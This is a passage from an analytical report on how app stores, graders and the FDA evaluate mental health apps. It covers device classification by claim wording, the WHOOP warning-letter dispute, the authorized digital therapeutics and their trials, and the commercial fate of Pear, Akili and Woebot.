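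However, graders often disagree. *By the numbers* (Carlo, Hosseini Ghomi and colleagues, 2019) compared reviews of the most downloaded behavioural health apps and found them "notably discordant" across rating frameworks. In *Alberta Rating Index for Apps*, ten people rated 11 mental health apps, using versions of one index adapted to their group. Occupational therapists scored the apps about 10 points lower on average than older adults did. By contrast, when the youth study's team rated the same apps with both MARS and another scale, ENLIGHT, the scores correlated at 0.94. The choice of scale may therefore matter less than who is scoring and what they care about.

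Disagreement between graders matters less when buyers can see the separate scores. A clinician may care most about trials, and a user about whether the app is bearable to open every day. Disagreement is a bigger problem if a store or health service requires a minimum total score, because an app might pass with one grader and fail with another.

Graders also have to keep up with apps that change constantly, and they need people to find their ratings. *Evidence of User-Expert Gaps in Health App Ratings and Implications for Practice* notes that most people find health apps through social media or their own searches in the stores, and few get a recommendation from a health professional. Even backing from a national health service did not guarantee that a library would last, as the NHS closed its public Apps Library in December 2021.

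### Whether stores should do more

Unlike the graders, the stores deal directly with buyers and can refuse an app. They already ask for outside proof in some cases. Apple accepts drug dosage calculators only from drug manufacturers, hospitals, insurers and similar bodies, or with approval from a regulator. Its reviewers have also asked the developer of an app that connects to medical hardware for a report or peer-reviewed study showing that it works as described. Asking the worry app's developer for a study would extend this practice.

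Judging that study would be much harder, because a reviewer would have to recognize an uncontrolled pilot or a weak control group. Apple and Google could hire people who can do this, but if the developer described the "ready to listen" refusal fairly, it gives little reason for confidence in how reviewers handle mental health now.

The stores also have a financial interest in the apps they review. Apple takes a commission on subscriptions sold through its store, whether or not the app works. Its standard rate has long been 30%, though it cut the rate to 25% in China and 26% in Taiwan during 2026 after talks with regulators there. Apple also offers a journal app and a conversational assistant, so it could be judging its competitors' evidence.

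A strict evidence rule would also let two companies decide which psychological treatments most phone users can easily get, at a time when competition authorities are trying to loosen their control. Developers can already distribute iPhone apps outside Apple's store in the EU, Japan and Brazil. In the EU and Japan, those apps go through a narrower check that still includes rule 1.4.1 but might not include a new evidence rule. Apple tells developers who dislike its terms that "there is always the open Internet," and a developer can turn a refused app into a website.

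These objections are strong against making stores judge whether a treatment works, but much weaker against simpler duties. A reviewer needs no clinical training to call a helpline, and Google could require developers to disclose the basis of a health claim, which it now only advises. The worry app's developer would then have to state "no study of this app" on its page, and buyers could weigh that for themselves. A developer could still cite a poor study, and deciding whether it is good enough would take the kind of clinical expertise and legal authority that medical device regulators have.

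## How the FDA decides whether a tool is a medical device

The FDA has that expertise and authority, but its authority covers only medical devices, and it has chosen not to use it on many apps that may legally be devices. FDA staff acknowledged in the 2025 briefing that the mix of medical devices and wellness apps has confused users.

To find out whether the FDA will regulate its app as a medical device, a company has to answer five questions. Does the app meet the statutory definition of a device? What does the evidence show about its intended use? Did Congress exclude this kind of software in 2016? Does the FDA's general wellness policy cover it? If not, has the FDA said that it does not intend to enforce its device requirements for such apps?

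### The five questions in order

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is an instrument, machine or similar article whose maker intends it to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Articles intended to affect the structure or a function of the body also count, unless they work mainly by chemical action or by being metabolized, as drugs do. Software can meet this definition without any hardware of its own. Because "mitigate" is broad, the definition alone might cover any app meant to make depression slightly easier to bear.

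Whether a tool is a device therefore depends largely on its intended use, which means the objective intent of the people legally responsible for its labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from what they say, how they designed the product and how they distribute it. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of an app that operates a small light, which is not a device if its maker offers it for general lighting but is one if the maker promotes it to doctors for examining patients. Advertisements and statements by company representatives also count as evidence, so a modest app store listing does not protect a company that promises a cure on its website.

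Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device on December 13, 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. Software is not a device if its maker intends it "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and it is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease or condition. Because this exclusion is statutory, the FDA cannot use device law to require a trial of such an app.

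The FDA's general wellness policy, currently set out in *General Wellness* (2026), covers products that make only wellness claims and pose a low safety risk. A company can make a wellness claim without mentioning any disease, by saying that its product helps with relaxation, stress, sleep, self-esteem or mental acuity. It can also mention a chronic condition, but only to say that a healthy lifestyle choice "may help to reduce the risk of" or "may help living well with" that condition, and only if the link is generally accepted in medicine.

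If a product meets both conditions, the FDA does not intend to examine whether it is a device or to enforce the rules on premarket review, registration, labelling, manufacturing quality or injury reporting. The agency adds that coverage under the policy does not mean anyone has shown the product to be safe or effective.

Some apps fail the wellness test and may well be devices, but the FDA has said that it does not currently intend to enforce the legal requirements that may apply to them. This is called enforcement discretion. The 2022 policy applies it to software that helps patients manage their own condition "without providing specific treatment or treatment suggestions". Coaching apps can qualify if they add to professional care and patients can use them safely without a professional's active oversight. For serious conditions, the maker must not intend the app to replace treatment or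 discourage people from seeking it. The guidance does not bind the FDA, so companies cannot count on this leniency lasting.

The agency concentrates its oversight on what remains. Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, a presentation to the agency's advisers, illustrated the scale with three mental health apps:

- An app that sends daily motivational tips to reduce stress is not a device.
- An app that offers people diagnosed with anxiety a "Skill of the Day", to help them maintain their coping skills, falls under enforcement discretion.
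- An app that provides computerized behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders, alongside treatment that a clinician supervises, is a device that the FDA regulates.

The tips app and the skills app might send their users much the same advice. The clearest difference is that only one maker names a diagnosis.

The FDA applies these tests to each function of an app separately, so an app can have one regulated function among several unregulated ones. It does not treat Apple or Google as a device manufacturer just because their app stores sell medical apps.

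### How the policy developed

The FDA drafted a policy on computer products in 1989 and withdrew it in 2005, by which time it no longer suited the medical software in use. On September 25, 2013, five years after the app stores opened, the agency issued its guidance on mobile medical apps. It revised the guidance in 2015, 2019 and 2022, according to the FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*.

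The 2022 version lists several mental health functions under enforcement discretion. They include coping-skills apps for people diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, anxiety or obsessive compulsive disorder, which may include audio messages to play when anxiety rises. Other apps send motivational guidance to people recovering from addiction, or use a phone's location to alert them when they are near a place they have marked as high-risk.

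The general wellness guidance followed in 2016, some months before the Cures Act. The FDA had already decided to leave many of these products alone when Congress removed some of them from its authority. The agency reissued both guidances on September 27, 2019, after the law changed.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA created a much larger but temporary exemption. On April 14, 2020, it issued a policy on software for psychiatric disorders, summarized in the law firm Covington's *FDA Issues COVID-19 Policy for Certain Digital Health Solutions* (2020). Muoio reported for MobiHealthNews that companies could sell such treatments without the premarket notification the FDA normally requires. The agency wanted patients to be able to get treatment at home. Goodwin's *FDA's COVID-19 Enforcement Policy for Digital Health* (2020) lists generalized anxiety disorder, major depression, insomnia and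 substance use disorder among the conditions covered, and notes that the policy extended to some non-prescription products.

Under the policy, a company could temporarily offer an app as a treatment for generalized anxiety disorder without clearance if it met certain conditions. The policy was tied to the public health emergency, which ended on May 11, 2023. The FDA gave companies another 180 days, until November 7, before its normal requirements returned. The episode indicates that the agency was willing to forgo advance review, even of software that claimed to treat serious disorders, when patients would otherwise have gone without a clinic visit.

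On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on general wellness and on clinical decision support (software that helps with medical decisions). It didn't ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes as unusual for changes of this size. Commissioner Marty Makary presented both documents as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, although neither specifically mentions AI.

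The main change to the wellness guidance concerned wearables. The FDA kept its two conditions but now counts more products as low risk, including some that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose, according to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026).

The decision support guidance is of little use to companies that sell mental health apps to the public. In the Cures Act, Congress also excluded some software that supports health professionals' decisions, provided the professional can review the basis for each recommendation. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the revised guidance still covers only software for professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing digital health policies apply to software for patients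 or caregivers. A company that sells an anxiety course to the public therefore has to rely on the wellness guidance and the 2022 software policy.

### The worry app in five wordings

The maker of the untested worry app could describe it in at least five ways without changing its code.

| Wording | Status | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| "Helps you relax" | Not a device | FDA wellness guidance: software that plays music to "soothe and relax" is not a device |
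| "Teaches relaxation, which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety" | Probably a wellness product, so no enforcement whether or not it is a device | FDA wellness guidance: a nearly identical sample claim for an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise |
| "Reduces worry and anxiety" | Unclear | No example matches; the answer depends on whether "anxiety" means a feeling or a condition |
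| "Helps people diagnosed with an anxiety disorder maintain their coping skills" | Possibly a device, but under enforcement discretion if the app fits the example | FDA software policy: the "Skill of the Day" example |
| "Treats generalized anxiety disorder" | A device that the FDA regulates | FDA wellness guidance: a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder is not a wellness claim |

"Helps you relax" is the safest wording, but it does not fully describe the app. In one exercise, users picture a feared event until it distresses them less, which is not relaxing at first. The FDA could treat that design as evidence of a medical purpose, but it has said it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products.

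The claim about living well with anxiety depends on its exact wording. In the questions at the end of the wellness guidance, the FDA asks whether the maker has "specifically expressed" the link to a disease in one of the two approved phrases. A maker who dropped "may help" would fail that test. The sample claim about anxiety is also an imperfect match because it concerns tracking daily habits. However, another sample allows an app to coach breathing and relaxation for people living with migraine.

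However, in the same guidance's discussion of sensors, the FDA writes that products are not wellness products if their labelling refers to specific diseases. Read literally, this would rule out the FDA's own sample claim about anxiety. The surrounding text suggests that it applies only to products that measure something in the body, but the FDA does not say so.

"Reduces worry and anxiety" is the hardest wording to classify, and it is close to the wording Big Health used when it offered Daylight to the public in 2019. If "anxiety" means the everyday feeling, the claim resembles stress management and counts as wellness. But the FDA's own sample claim uses "anxiety" as the name of a chronic condition. If it has that meaning here, the claim mentions a condition without using an approved phrase, and "reduces" sounds much like "mitigates".

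The coping-skills wording might not cover the whole app either. In the FDA's example, the software helps patients maintain their skills, while the worry app teaches a full course from the beginning. That looks like specific treatment, which the agency's general description of this group excludes. A version that offered one familiar technique a day would fit the wording much better.

Only the claim "treats generalized anxiety disorder" clearly requires the company to go to the FDA before selling the app. The agency's existing category of computerized behavioural therapy covers products used alongside clinician-supervised treatment. Since the worry app has no clinician, its maker would also have to show that people can use it safely and effectively on their own. The company has no evidence to submit, so it has a strong incentive to choose a milder wording.

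If the company replaced the fixed text with an LLM, it would still face the same five questions, but the answers might change. FDA staff wrote in the 2025 briefing that the approach also applies to generative AI. Under the 2022 policy, the FDA oversees software that analyses a patient's information and recommends treatment for that patient. An LLM that writes exercises for someone who has just described panic attacks comes closer to that than a fixed course does.

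### Where the test breaks down

A test based on purpose makes sense for the light app because the medical purpose brings a new risk. A light that fails during an eye examination matters more than one that fails during a search for keys. But someone with generalized anxiety disorder might download the worry app under any of the five wordings and do the same exercises.

The wording of the store listing still affects the risk somewhat, because it influences how people use the app. A person who believes that the app treats their disorder may be more likely to put off seeing a therapist than one who expects only calmer days. But the wording does not change whether the exercises help or whether any of them makes some users worse.

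The wellness policy's second condition, low risk, should exclude dangerous products with harmless labels, and for hardware it does. For example, the FDA refuses wellness status to a brain stimulator that promises only better memory, because of the risks of electrical stimulation. To decide whether a product is low risk, the agency asks whether it pierces the skin, is implanted, or involves a technology, such as lasers or radiation, that may endanger people without specific controls.

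Software passes the first two questions automatically, and none of the hazards listed in the guidance resemble the ways a mental health app might hurt someone. The problems Martinengo and colleagues found, such as wrong crisis numbers and chatbots that did not follow up on hopelessness, come from an app's content and omissions.

The FDA can infer that software is low risk from what its maker claims about it. One of the agency's examples is an app that records workouts to help users maintain "good cardiovascular health". The FDA acknowledges that such recording carries risks, including inaccuracy, but concludes that it poses no safety risk "in the absence of disease or medical condition claims". By the same reasoning, a mental health app would be judged safer if its maker removed the word "disorder" from its claims.

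The guidance may offer a way out of this circularity. The FDA recommends considering whether it already regulates products of the same type, and it does regulate computerized behavioural therapy. On that basis, eight weeks of CBT exercises for worry might not be low risk, however the maker labels them. But "the same type" could depend on intended use, and then the answer would again depend on the maker's description. The guidance's examples don't resolve this, because none involves psychological treatment.

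There is no reliable count of how often the FDA has acted against mental health apps. A low number could mean either that companies keep to the permitted wording or that nobody is checking. Makers of wellness apps do not have to register their products or report injuries, so the agency lacks two routine ways of learning about problems. It can still read what companies publish, which contributed to a dispute with the wearables company WHOOP in 2025.

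### The WHOOP dispute

WHOOP, which sells a fitness band with a subscription, offered a feature called Blood Pressure Insights that gave users a daily estimate of their systolic and diastolic blood pressure. The company met FDA staff twice in May 2025 and then wrote to argue that the feature was wellness software, which Congress had excluded from the device definition. The agency rejected that argument in a July 14 warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025).

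The FDA reasoned that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, so WHOOP's feature was a device even though the company said it was not for diagnosis. The agency also cited the green, yellow and orange gauge that displayed the readings and the company's promise of "medical-grade" insights. Some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension, which the FDA took as evidence that WHOOP's disclaimers did not work.

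The agency also did not accept that the feature was low risk. A falsely low reading could reassure someone with high blood pressure and delay treatment, which could lead to harm as serious as a stroke. The FDA added that it already regulates other products that estimate blood pressure, and a similar comparison with regulated products could count against a CBT app.

Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, called the letter's approach aggressive and pointed out that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had recently told a House committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearables. Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, objected that almost any body measurement can help with a diagnosis. Karow argued that, by the FDA's logic, bathroom scales would be medical devices because weight is part of diagnosing obesity, and Congress's exclusion would have no effect.

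Karow, a medical technology consultant, also criticized WHOOP. The company sold the feature in its most expensive subscription, alongside functions that the FDA had cleared as medical devices, while insisting that this one was not medical. It kept selling the feature during the dispute. In August 2025 it said that it would not disable the tool, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

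The January 2026 wellness guidance then changed the rules to allow non-invasive products to estimate blood pressure for wellness purposes, as long as they do not claim clinical accuracy, prompt medical action or substitute for an authorized device. One example is a wrist-worn product that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure. Later that month, Karow found that WHOOP had removed the "medical-grade" language but changed little else in its interface or marketing.

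The FDA closed the case on June 17, 2026. In its closeout letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), the agency cited WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling, along with the updated guidance. A company spokesperson called the changes "purely visual" and said they did not interfere with the feature's benefits, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*.

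Rewording and redesigning the feature helped WHOOP, but so did the FDA's rewriting of its policy during the dispute. The agency said that it did not intend to enforce device requirements against the modified version, and it limited the decision to that version. It did not declare that the feature was no longer a device, but WHOOP could keep estimating blood pressure without the authorization that the FDA had demanded a year earlier.

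The reasoning in the warning letter could have caused problems for mental health apps. Exercises designed to treat generalized anxiety disorder are arguably as closely associated with that disorder as a blood pressure reading is with hypertension, even if they are labeled only as a way to feel calmer. The FDA could still make this argument, since a product's design remains evidence of its intended use. After the WHOOP decision, however, a company would have a much better chance of rebutting it by changing the label and making a few changes to the screen.

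The new rules for wearables also let a wellness product show values that resemble clinical ones only if testing or published research has validated them. So WHOOP needs evidence that its blood pressure readings are accurate, but the worry app's maker doesn't need evidence that eight weeks of exercises bring calmer days. Apple's review rules have the same imbalance.

### The case for leaving wellness apps alone

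The first argument for the policy is the size of the market. If each of the tens of thousands of mental health apps needed review, staff would have to assess sleep sounds and mood diaries alongside software that controls insulin pumps. The agency's device centre has also had cuts, although Mondaq's *FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry That Wellness Claims Only Go So Far* observed that its staff still seemed to move quickly against WHOOP, sending the warning letter two months after first meeting the company. A small staff can handle one well-known product that fast, but this doesn't show that it could monitor a whole market.

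Most of these apps probably pose little danger. Inspirational quotes were the most common feature in the large audit by Lau and colleagues, and a controlled trial of an app that sends quotes would not be worth the money. The cost of a trial might also stop a small developer from releasing a useful tool. Makary wants companies to know that if their software is "simply providing information, they can do that without FDA regulation" (quoted in Karow). According to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026), he told Fox News that the agency would not shut down ChatGPT or Google over a single inaccurate result but would "just guard against major safety concerns".

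This is a convincing case against reviewing every app before it goes on sale. It is less convincing for a course of psychiatric treatment that its maker sells as relaxation, because such an app does more than provide information. A shortage of staff also does not explain why the makers of such apps need not report serious injuries. The FDA cannot guard against major safety concerns that it never hears about, and reading the reports would take far less work than reviewing every app in advance.

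The FDA could change its own policy to ask for such reports from makers of apps that are legally devices but fall under enforcement discretion. For software that the Cures Act excludes, Congress would have to change the law.

A company can sell an untested app immediately if it doesn't claim that the app treats a disorder. A competitor that wants to make that claim has to pay for a trial and wait for the FDA's decision. Whether the claim is worth the expense depends on how many doctors will prescribe the product and whether insurers will pay for it.

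## What happened to tools that sought FDA authorization

The FDA authorized its first psychiatric app, Pear Therapeutics' reSET, in September 2017, and had authorized at least ten more products by the end of July 2026. Most of these products had been tested in better trials than the typical app in the stores, but several of their makers struggled commercially. Pear went bankrupt in 2023, and the maker of the first authorized video game for attention problems gave up on prescriptions the same year.

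### De Novo requests and 510(k) clearance

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A new kind of device starts in class III, the highest, even if it poses little risk, so its maker would need premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. FDA's *Classification of the Digital Therapy Device for Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder* (2024) describes how companies avoid this requirement.

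A company can file a De Novo request if no similar product is on sale. The company sends the FDA its software documentation and clinical data and asks the agency to put the product in class I or II. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type and usually sets "special controls", which are conditions that every product of that type must meet.

Later companies can use a 510(k), a filing that compares the new product with a predicate, which is a similar device already legally on sale. The FDA clears the product if it is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate, meaning that it has the same intended use and any differences don't raise new questions of safety or effectiveness.

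reSET created the type called "computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders". The FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics republishes, lists its special controls. The company must describe a validated therapy for the disorder and supply clinical data validating that therapy as the device delivers it. It must document and test the software. The label must warn that the product is neither a standalone therapy nor a replacement for medication, and doctors must get a summary of the trial.

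These conditions are fairly demanding, since most 510(k) filings for other kinds of device contain no clinical trial. But they don't specify a control group, a number of patients or a minimum benefit. This leaves developers a lot of latitude, as reSET's own trial shows. Its 507 patients got either usual treatment or a reduced version of it plus a desktop edition of reSET. In weeks 9 to 12, 29.7% of the reSET group were abstinent, compared with 16.0% of the others.

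Everyone in the trial knew which treatment they were getting, and only the reSET group could earn prizes for clean drug tests and finished lessons. Most prizes were worth about a dollar, and a few were worth $80 to $100. Such rewards can treat addiction on their own, so the trial could not isolate the effect of the lessons. Among patients whose main drug was an opioid, 5.7% of the reSET group were abstinent, compared with 15.9% of the other group. The FDA responded by excluding those patients on the label and specifying that clinics should use reSET alongside a reward programme.

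The table lists the products in this type and in the one for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

| Product and date | Use | Route | Main trial and control | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reSET, September 2017 | Substance use disorder | De Novo | 507 adults; usual treatment | 29.7% abstinent, against 16.0% |
| reSET-O, December 2018 | Opioid use disorder, with buprenorphine | 510(k) | 170 adults; same care without the program | 82.4% stayed in treatment, against 68.4% |
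| Somryst, March 2020 | Chronic insomnia | 510(k) | Two trials of an earlier web version, 303 and 1,149 adults; online health information | Insomnia fell more than in controls in both |
| EndeavorRx, June 2020 | Attention in children with ADHD | De Novo | 348 children; a different game | Attention score rose 0.93, against 0.03 |
| Rejoyn, March 2024 | Major depression, with an antidepressant | 510(k) | 386 adults; sham | Depression score fell 1.78 points more; not statistically significant |
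| MamaLift Plus, April 2024 | Postpartum depression | 510(k) | 141 participants; sham | Met its goal, based on a four-point improvement in depression score |
| EndeavorOTC, June 2024 | Attention in adults with ADHD | 510(k) | Adults with ADHD; no control group | Attention score rose 6.46 |
| SleepioRx, August 2024 | Chronic insomnia | 510(k) | 336 adults; sleep hygiene education | Insomnia score 2.37 points lower |
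| Daylight, August 2024 | Generalized anxiety disorder | 510(k) | 351 adults; education about anxiety | Anxiety score 3.58 points lower |
| Prismira, June 2025 | Attention in adults with ADHD | 510(k) | 560 adults; sham | Attention score rose 1.09, significantly more than with sham |
| Motivista (CT-155), July 2026 | Negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as lost motivation | 510(k) | 457 adults; a control app | Symptom score fell 2.6 points more |

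### How one product opens the way for the next

Otsuka named Pear's reSET as the predicate for Rejoyn, and Click Therapeutics then named Rejoyn as the predicate for Motivista. In two steps, the FDA went from authorizing reSET, a program for drug use, to authorizing Motivista, a 16-week app for schizophrenia. Big Health used another Pear product, Somryst, as the predicate for both Daylight and SleepioRx more than a year after Pear's bankruptcy.

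Each company in this chain needed its own evidence, because the special controls for this device type require clinical data on every new product. Motivista's trial is among the strongest in the table. According to the FDA's summary, the control app demanded similar daily effort, and the result had a *p*-value of 0.0003, meaning that a difference at least this large would have a 0.03% probability if the treatment did nothing. Seven Motivista users and four controls reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour during the trial, but these numbers are too small to interpret. Only four participants were aged 18 to 21, so the FDA accepted an argument based on other schizophrenia research that the app would work in that group too.

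The ADHD products show how a predicate, the earlier device to which a new one is compared, can lower expectations. EndeavorRx is a video game in which children steer and tap at targets, and its trial measured attention with a computerized test. Parents' and clinicians' ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the groups, according to the FDA's summary. Five years later Lumos Labs, which makes the brain-training app Lumosity, sought clearance for Prismira with EndeavorRx as the predicate. Prismira's users gained 1.09 points on the same test, less than the 1.4 points experts consider the smallest clinically important change. In the filing published by the FDA, Lumos Labs pointed out that this was still more than the 0.93 points for EndeavorRx.

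EndeavorOTC's gain of 6.46 looks far better than either, but the trial had no control group, so some of the gain could come from practice at the test or from choosing people who had scored badly on the day of screening. The special controls for the ADHD device type require a validated measure and a record of all adverse events, and an uncontrolled study can supply both.

The 510(k) route has not been reliably quicker, either. Pear filed for reSET on May 16, 2016, and RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN160018* dates the decision to September 14, 2017, 486 days later. The reSET-O filing took 374 days, according to FDA's record. MamaLift Plus took 517 days, as *K223515 MamaLift Plus* reports, which is longer than reSET took as the first such product. These totals may include time the companies spent answering FDA's questions.

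The maker of the untested worry app could not easily follow any of these companies' routes to authorization. The app would fall outside the behavioural therapy device type because no clinician is involved, and it would probably need its own De Novo request. The ADHD device type has no prescription requirement, so EndeavorOTC could go on sale directly to adults.

### Rejoyn's disputed result

Rejoyn's trial, Mirai, was well designed by the standards of the field. Investigators screened 1,034 people and randomly assigned 386 to Rejoyn or its sham, the memory task with shapes. Participants did not know the trial's hypothesis, and independent assessors rated their depression on a scale from 0 to 60.

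Otsuka had to set its criteria for the analysis before the trial ended. It chose to count participants who had completed at least one session and had a depression rating at the start and at least once afterwards, and 354 met those conditions. It set the threshold for *p* at 0.049. After six weeks, the Rejoyn group had improved by 9.03 points and the sham group by 7.25. The difference of 1.78 had a *p*-value of 0.0568, so the trial missed its main goal.

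Otsuka also analysed all 386 participants, using statistical estimates for missing scores, and found a difference of 2.12 points (*p* = 0.0211). In the summary published by FDA, which 510(k) applicants write themselves, Otsuka presents this result first and then acknowledges that the result of the planned analysis was not significant.

The second analysis is defensible. Statisticians generally prefer to count everyone they randomized, because dropping people afterwards can unbalance the groups. If Otsuka had chosen this analysis in advance, the trial would have succeeded. But a company that can choose between two analyses after seeing both has two chances to succeed, which the threshold is meant to prevent. The larger analysis also depends more on estimates of missing ratings. Even in the planned analysis, only 319 of the 354 people had a depression rating at week six.

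Participants' own depression questionnaires favoured Rejoyn by 1.58 points (*p* = 0.0029), and investigators' ratings of overall severity also favoured it. Otsuka did not correct these secondary results for the number of comparisons it made, so they are only supporting evidence for the main result. No investigator attributed an adverse event to the app.

I would put less weight on which side of 0.049 the result fell than on its size.

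 The confidence interval around the planned result implies a standard deviation of roughly 8.8 points, which gives

*d* = 1.78 / 8.8 = 0.20,

a small effect by the usual convention. Antidepressants themselves beat placebo by only about 0.3 in the large meta-analysis that Cipriani and colleagues published in 2018, and Rejoyn's benefit came on top of an antidepressant. Four weeks after the exercises ended, however, the gap between the groups had shrunk to 1.03 points.

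The FDA could clear Rejoyn even though its trial missed its main goal, because the special controls require validating data but not a particular *p*-value. A doctor who learns only that Rejoyn is "FDA-cleared" would not know about the missed goal, or that SleepioRx's insomnia result was much clearer (*d* = 0.61, according to the summary republished by Innolitics).

### The attempt to approve developers instead of products

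While the FDA was reviewing reSET, it was considering a quite different system. A review that takes more than a year suits a product that stays the same, but companies update software constantly. In 2017 the agency started the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and Pear.

The FDA planned to examine how a company designed, tested and monitored its software, including its attention to patient safety and cybersecurity. A company that passed could sell lower-risk software without advance review and get a shorter review for riskier products. In return, it would collect data on how its products performed after launch.

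In its final report, in September 2022, the FDA concluded that it would need new legislation to adopt this approach. Device law ties each authorization to a product and the evidence for it, so during the pilot the agency had to test its ideas within the ordinary De Novo process. A De Novo order also opens a device type to any later company with an equivalent product, which makes it poorly suited to rewarding only the developers that the FDA has vetted.

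Pre-Cert might have worked well for faults that a careful company would catch, such as wrong helpline numbers, but it seems less likely that it could have established benefit. It took a trial to find that patients who mainly used opioids did worse with reSET, and an inspection of Pear's offices would not have revealed this.

### Pear, Akili and Woebot

Pear had three authorized products when it went public in December 2021, in a deal that valued it at about $1.6 billion. Its 2022 revenue was $12.7 million. It filed for bankruptcy on April 7, 2023, and buyers paid roughly $6 million in total for its assets. Chief executive Corey McCann wrote that day that the products helped patients and saved money and that doctors would prescribe them, but that insurers could still refuse to pay.

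Akili, which made EndeavorRx, had the same difficulty with insurers. In June 2023 it released EndeavorOTC under the FDA's temporary pandemic policy, a year before the agency cleared it. That September, Akili announced that it would move from prescriptions to direct sales and cut about 40% of its staff. Virtual Therapeutics agreed in 2024 to buy the company for about $34 million.

Woebot Health never obtained FDA authorization for its chatbot, which delivered CBT through scripted replies. About 1.5 million people had used the app by the time the company closed it on June 30, 2025. Founder Alison Darcy told the health news site STAT that the main reason for the shutdown was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She also said that AI was moving faster than the FDA, which had not worked out how to regulate the LLMs the company wanted to use.

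The second part of that explanation is stronger than the first. *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (Venable, 2025) confirms that the FDA still had not authorized any generative AI tool for mental health in December 2025. But software with fixed content could win authorization. In 2021 the FDA granted "breakthrough" status, a form of priority help, to a treatment for postpartum depression that Woebot was developing. Curio, a much smaller company, won clearance for MamaLift Plus for the same condition in 2024.

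Curio's trial was small, with 141 participants according to HLTH (2024). *Evaluating the Efficacy of MamaLift Plus Digital Therapeutic Mobile App*, the published account by Dixit, Malladi and colleagues, was written entirely by people who worked at the company. So a small company could meet the FDA's requirements, though one that also had to support a free app with a large audience may not have been able to.

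### Medicare starts to pay

Pear's products had no obvious place in Medicare, which can pay only for categories of benefit that Congress has defined, and prescription software was not one of them. Medicare found a partial solution by treating the software as a supply that a clinician provides during treatment. When Big Health announced its clearance in August 2024, in *US FDA Grants Clearance for SleepioRx*, it called the proposed payments a promising way to reach more patients. The codes took effect in January 2025:

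- **G0552** pays for supplying the device and teaching the patient to use it.
- **G0553** pays for the first 20 minutes a clinician spends each month managing the treatment.
- **G0554** pays for each further 20 minutes in that month.

Only products with FDA authorization qualify for Medicare's payment codes. Medicare at first limited the codes to the behavioural therapy device type created by reSET's authorization, then added the ADHD type for 2026. For the first time, authorization gave products access to a large public payer that was unavailable to wellness apps.

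Medicare payment for these tools is uncertain because the program set national rates for the clinician's time but left the price of the device to the regional contractors that process its claims. Clinicians must also pay for the software before billing for it, so a small practice takes a financial risk with every prescription.

Many of these products are also a poor match for Medicare's patients. Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, and nobody in Rejoyn's trial was older than 64. Hardly any children or new mothers have Medicare. Motivista may fit better, because many people with schizophrenia qualify for Medicare before 65 through disability, and 80% of participants in its trial were unemployed. For most of the other products, private insurers and state Medicaid programmes matter more, and Medicare's decision does not bind them.

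### Whether authorization was worth seeking

Other developers could reasonably conclude from this that they should sell first and seek authorization later, if at all. Big Health sold both of its products before seeking authorization for them. Fierce Healthcare's *Big Health clinches FDA clearance of its digital therapeutic for insomnia, SleepioRx* notes that the prescription version is based on the existing Sleepio. A company that sells first has income and users before it pays for a pivotal trial, and it loses little if the trial fails.

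The first company to get a type of device authorized also gets no protection from competitors. Once Pear had established the device type, anyone could cite its products as predicates. Rivals still had to pay for trials, but they knew what the FDA would accept.

Even companies that succeeded have been cautious. Pharmaphorum's *Scoop* reports that Lumos Labs did not publicize Prismira's clearance in June 2025. Lumosity's *ADHD Treatment Powered by Brain Training* invites people to sign up for news of when the product, renamed LumosityRx, will be available. Mansour's *Boehringer, Click Move CT-155 to Frontline in Schizophrenia* reports that the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim gave Click its commercial rights in Motivista after the trial succeeded. Boehringer also invested $50 million in Click, so it still had faith in the product but preferred that Click sell it.

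Another explanation for the failures is that the products were weak and few people wanted them. Insurers had reason for doubt. reSET's trial combined the software with prizes, and EndeavorRx improved a test score but did not clearly improve what parents saw. Michelle Colder Carras, a researcher with no ties to Akili, asked in PsychiatryOnline whether the game would "really make a difference in how children function with family or friends". An insurer that declines to pay for such a product may be sensibly judging whether the benefit is worth the price, which the FDA does not consider.

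Akili's history supports this view. Once it sold directly to adults, it no longer needed doctors or insurers, but it still did not find enough customers to remain independent. Pear's history is harder to interpret because patients rarely had dependable insurance coverage for its products. Both companies also spent heavily in expectation of a market that did not yet exist, which could have ruined them even if their products had been better.

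SleepioRx, Daylight and Motivista should provide a fairer test of whether authorized tools can succeed commercially. They have clearer trial results than EndeavorRx or Rejoyn, and they reached the market when at least one large payer had a way to pay for them. If they also fail, weak evidence alone will not explain it.

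## How European medical device rules treat mental health software

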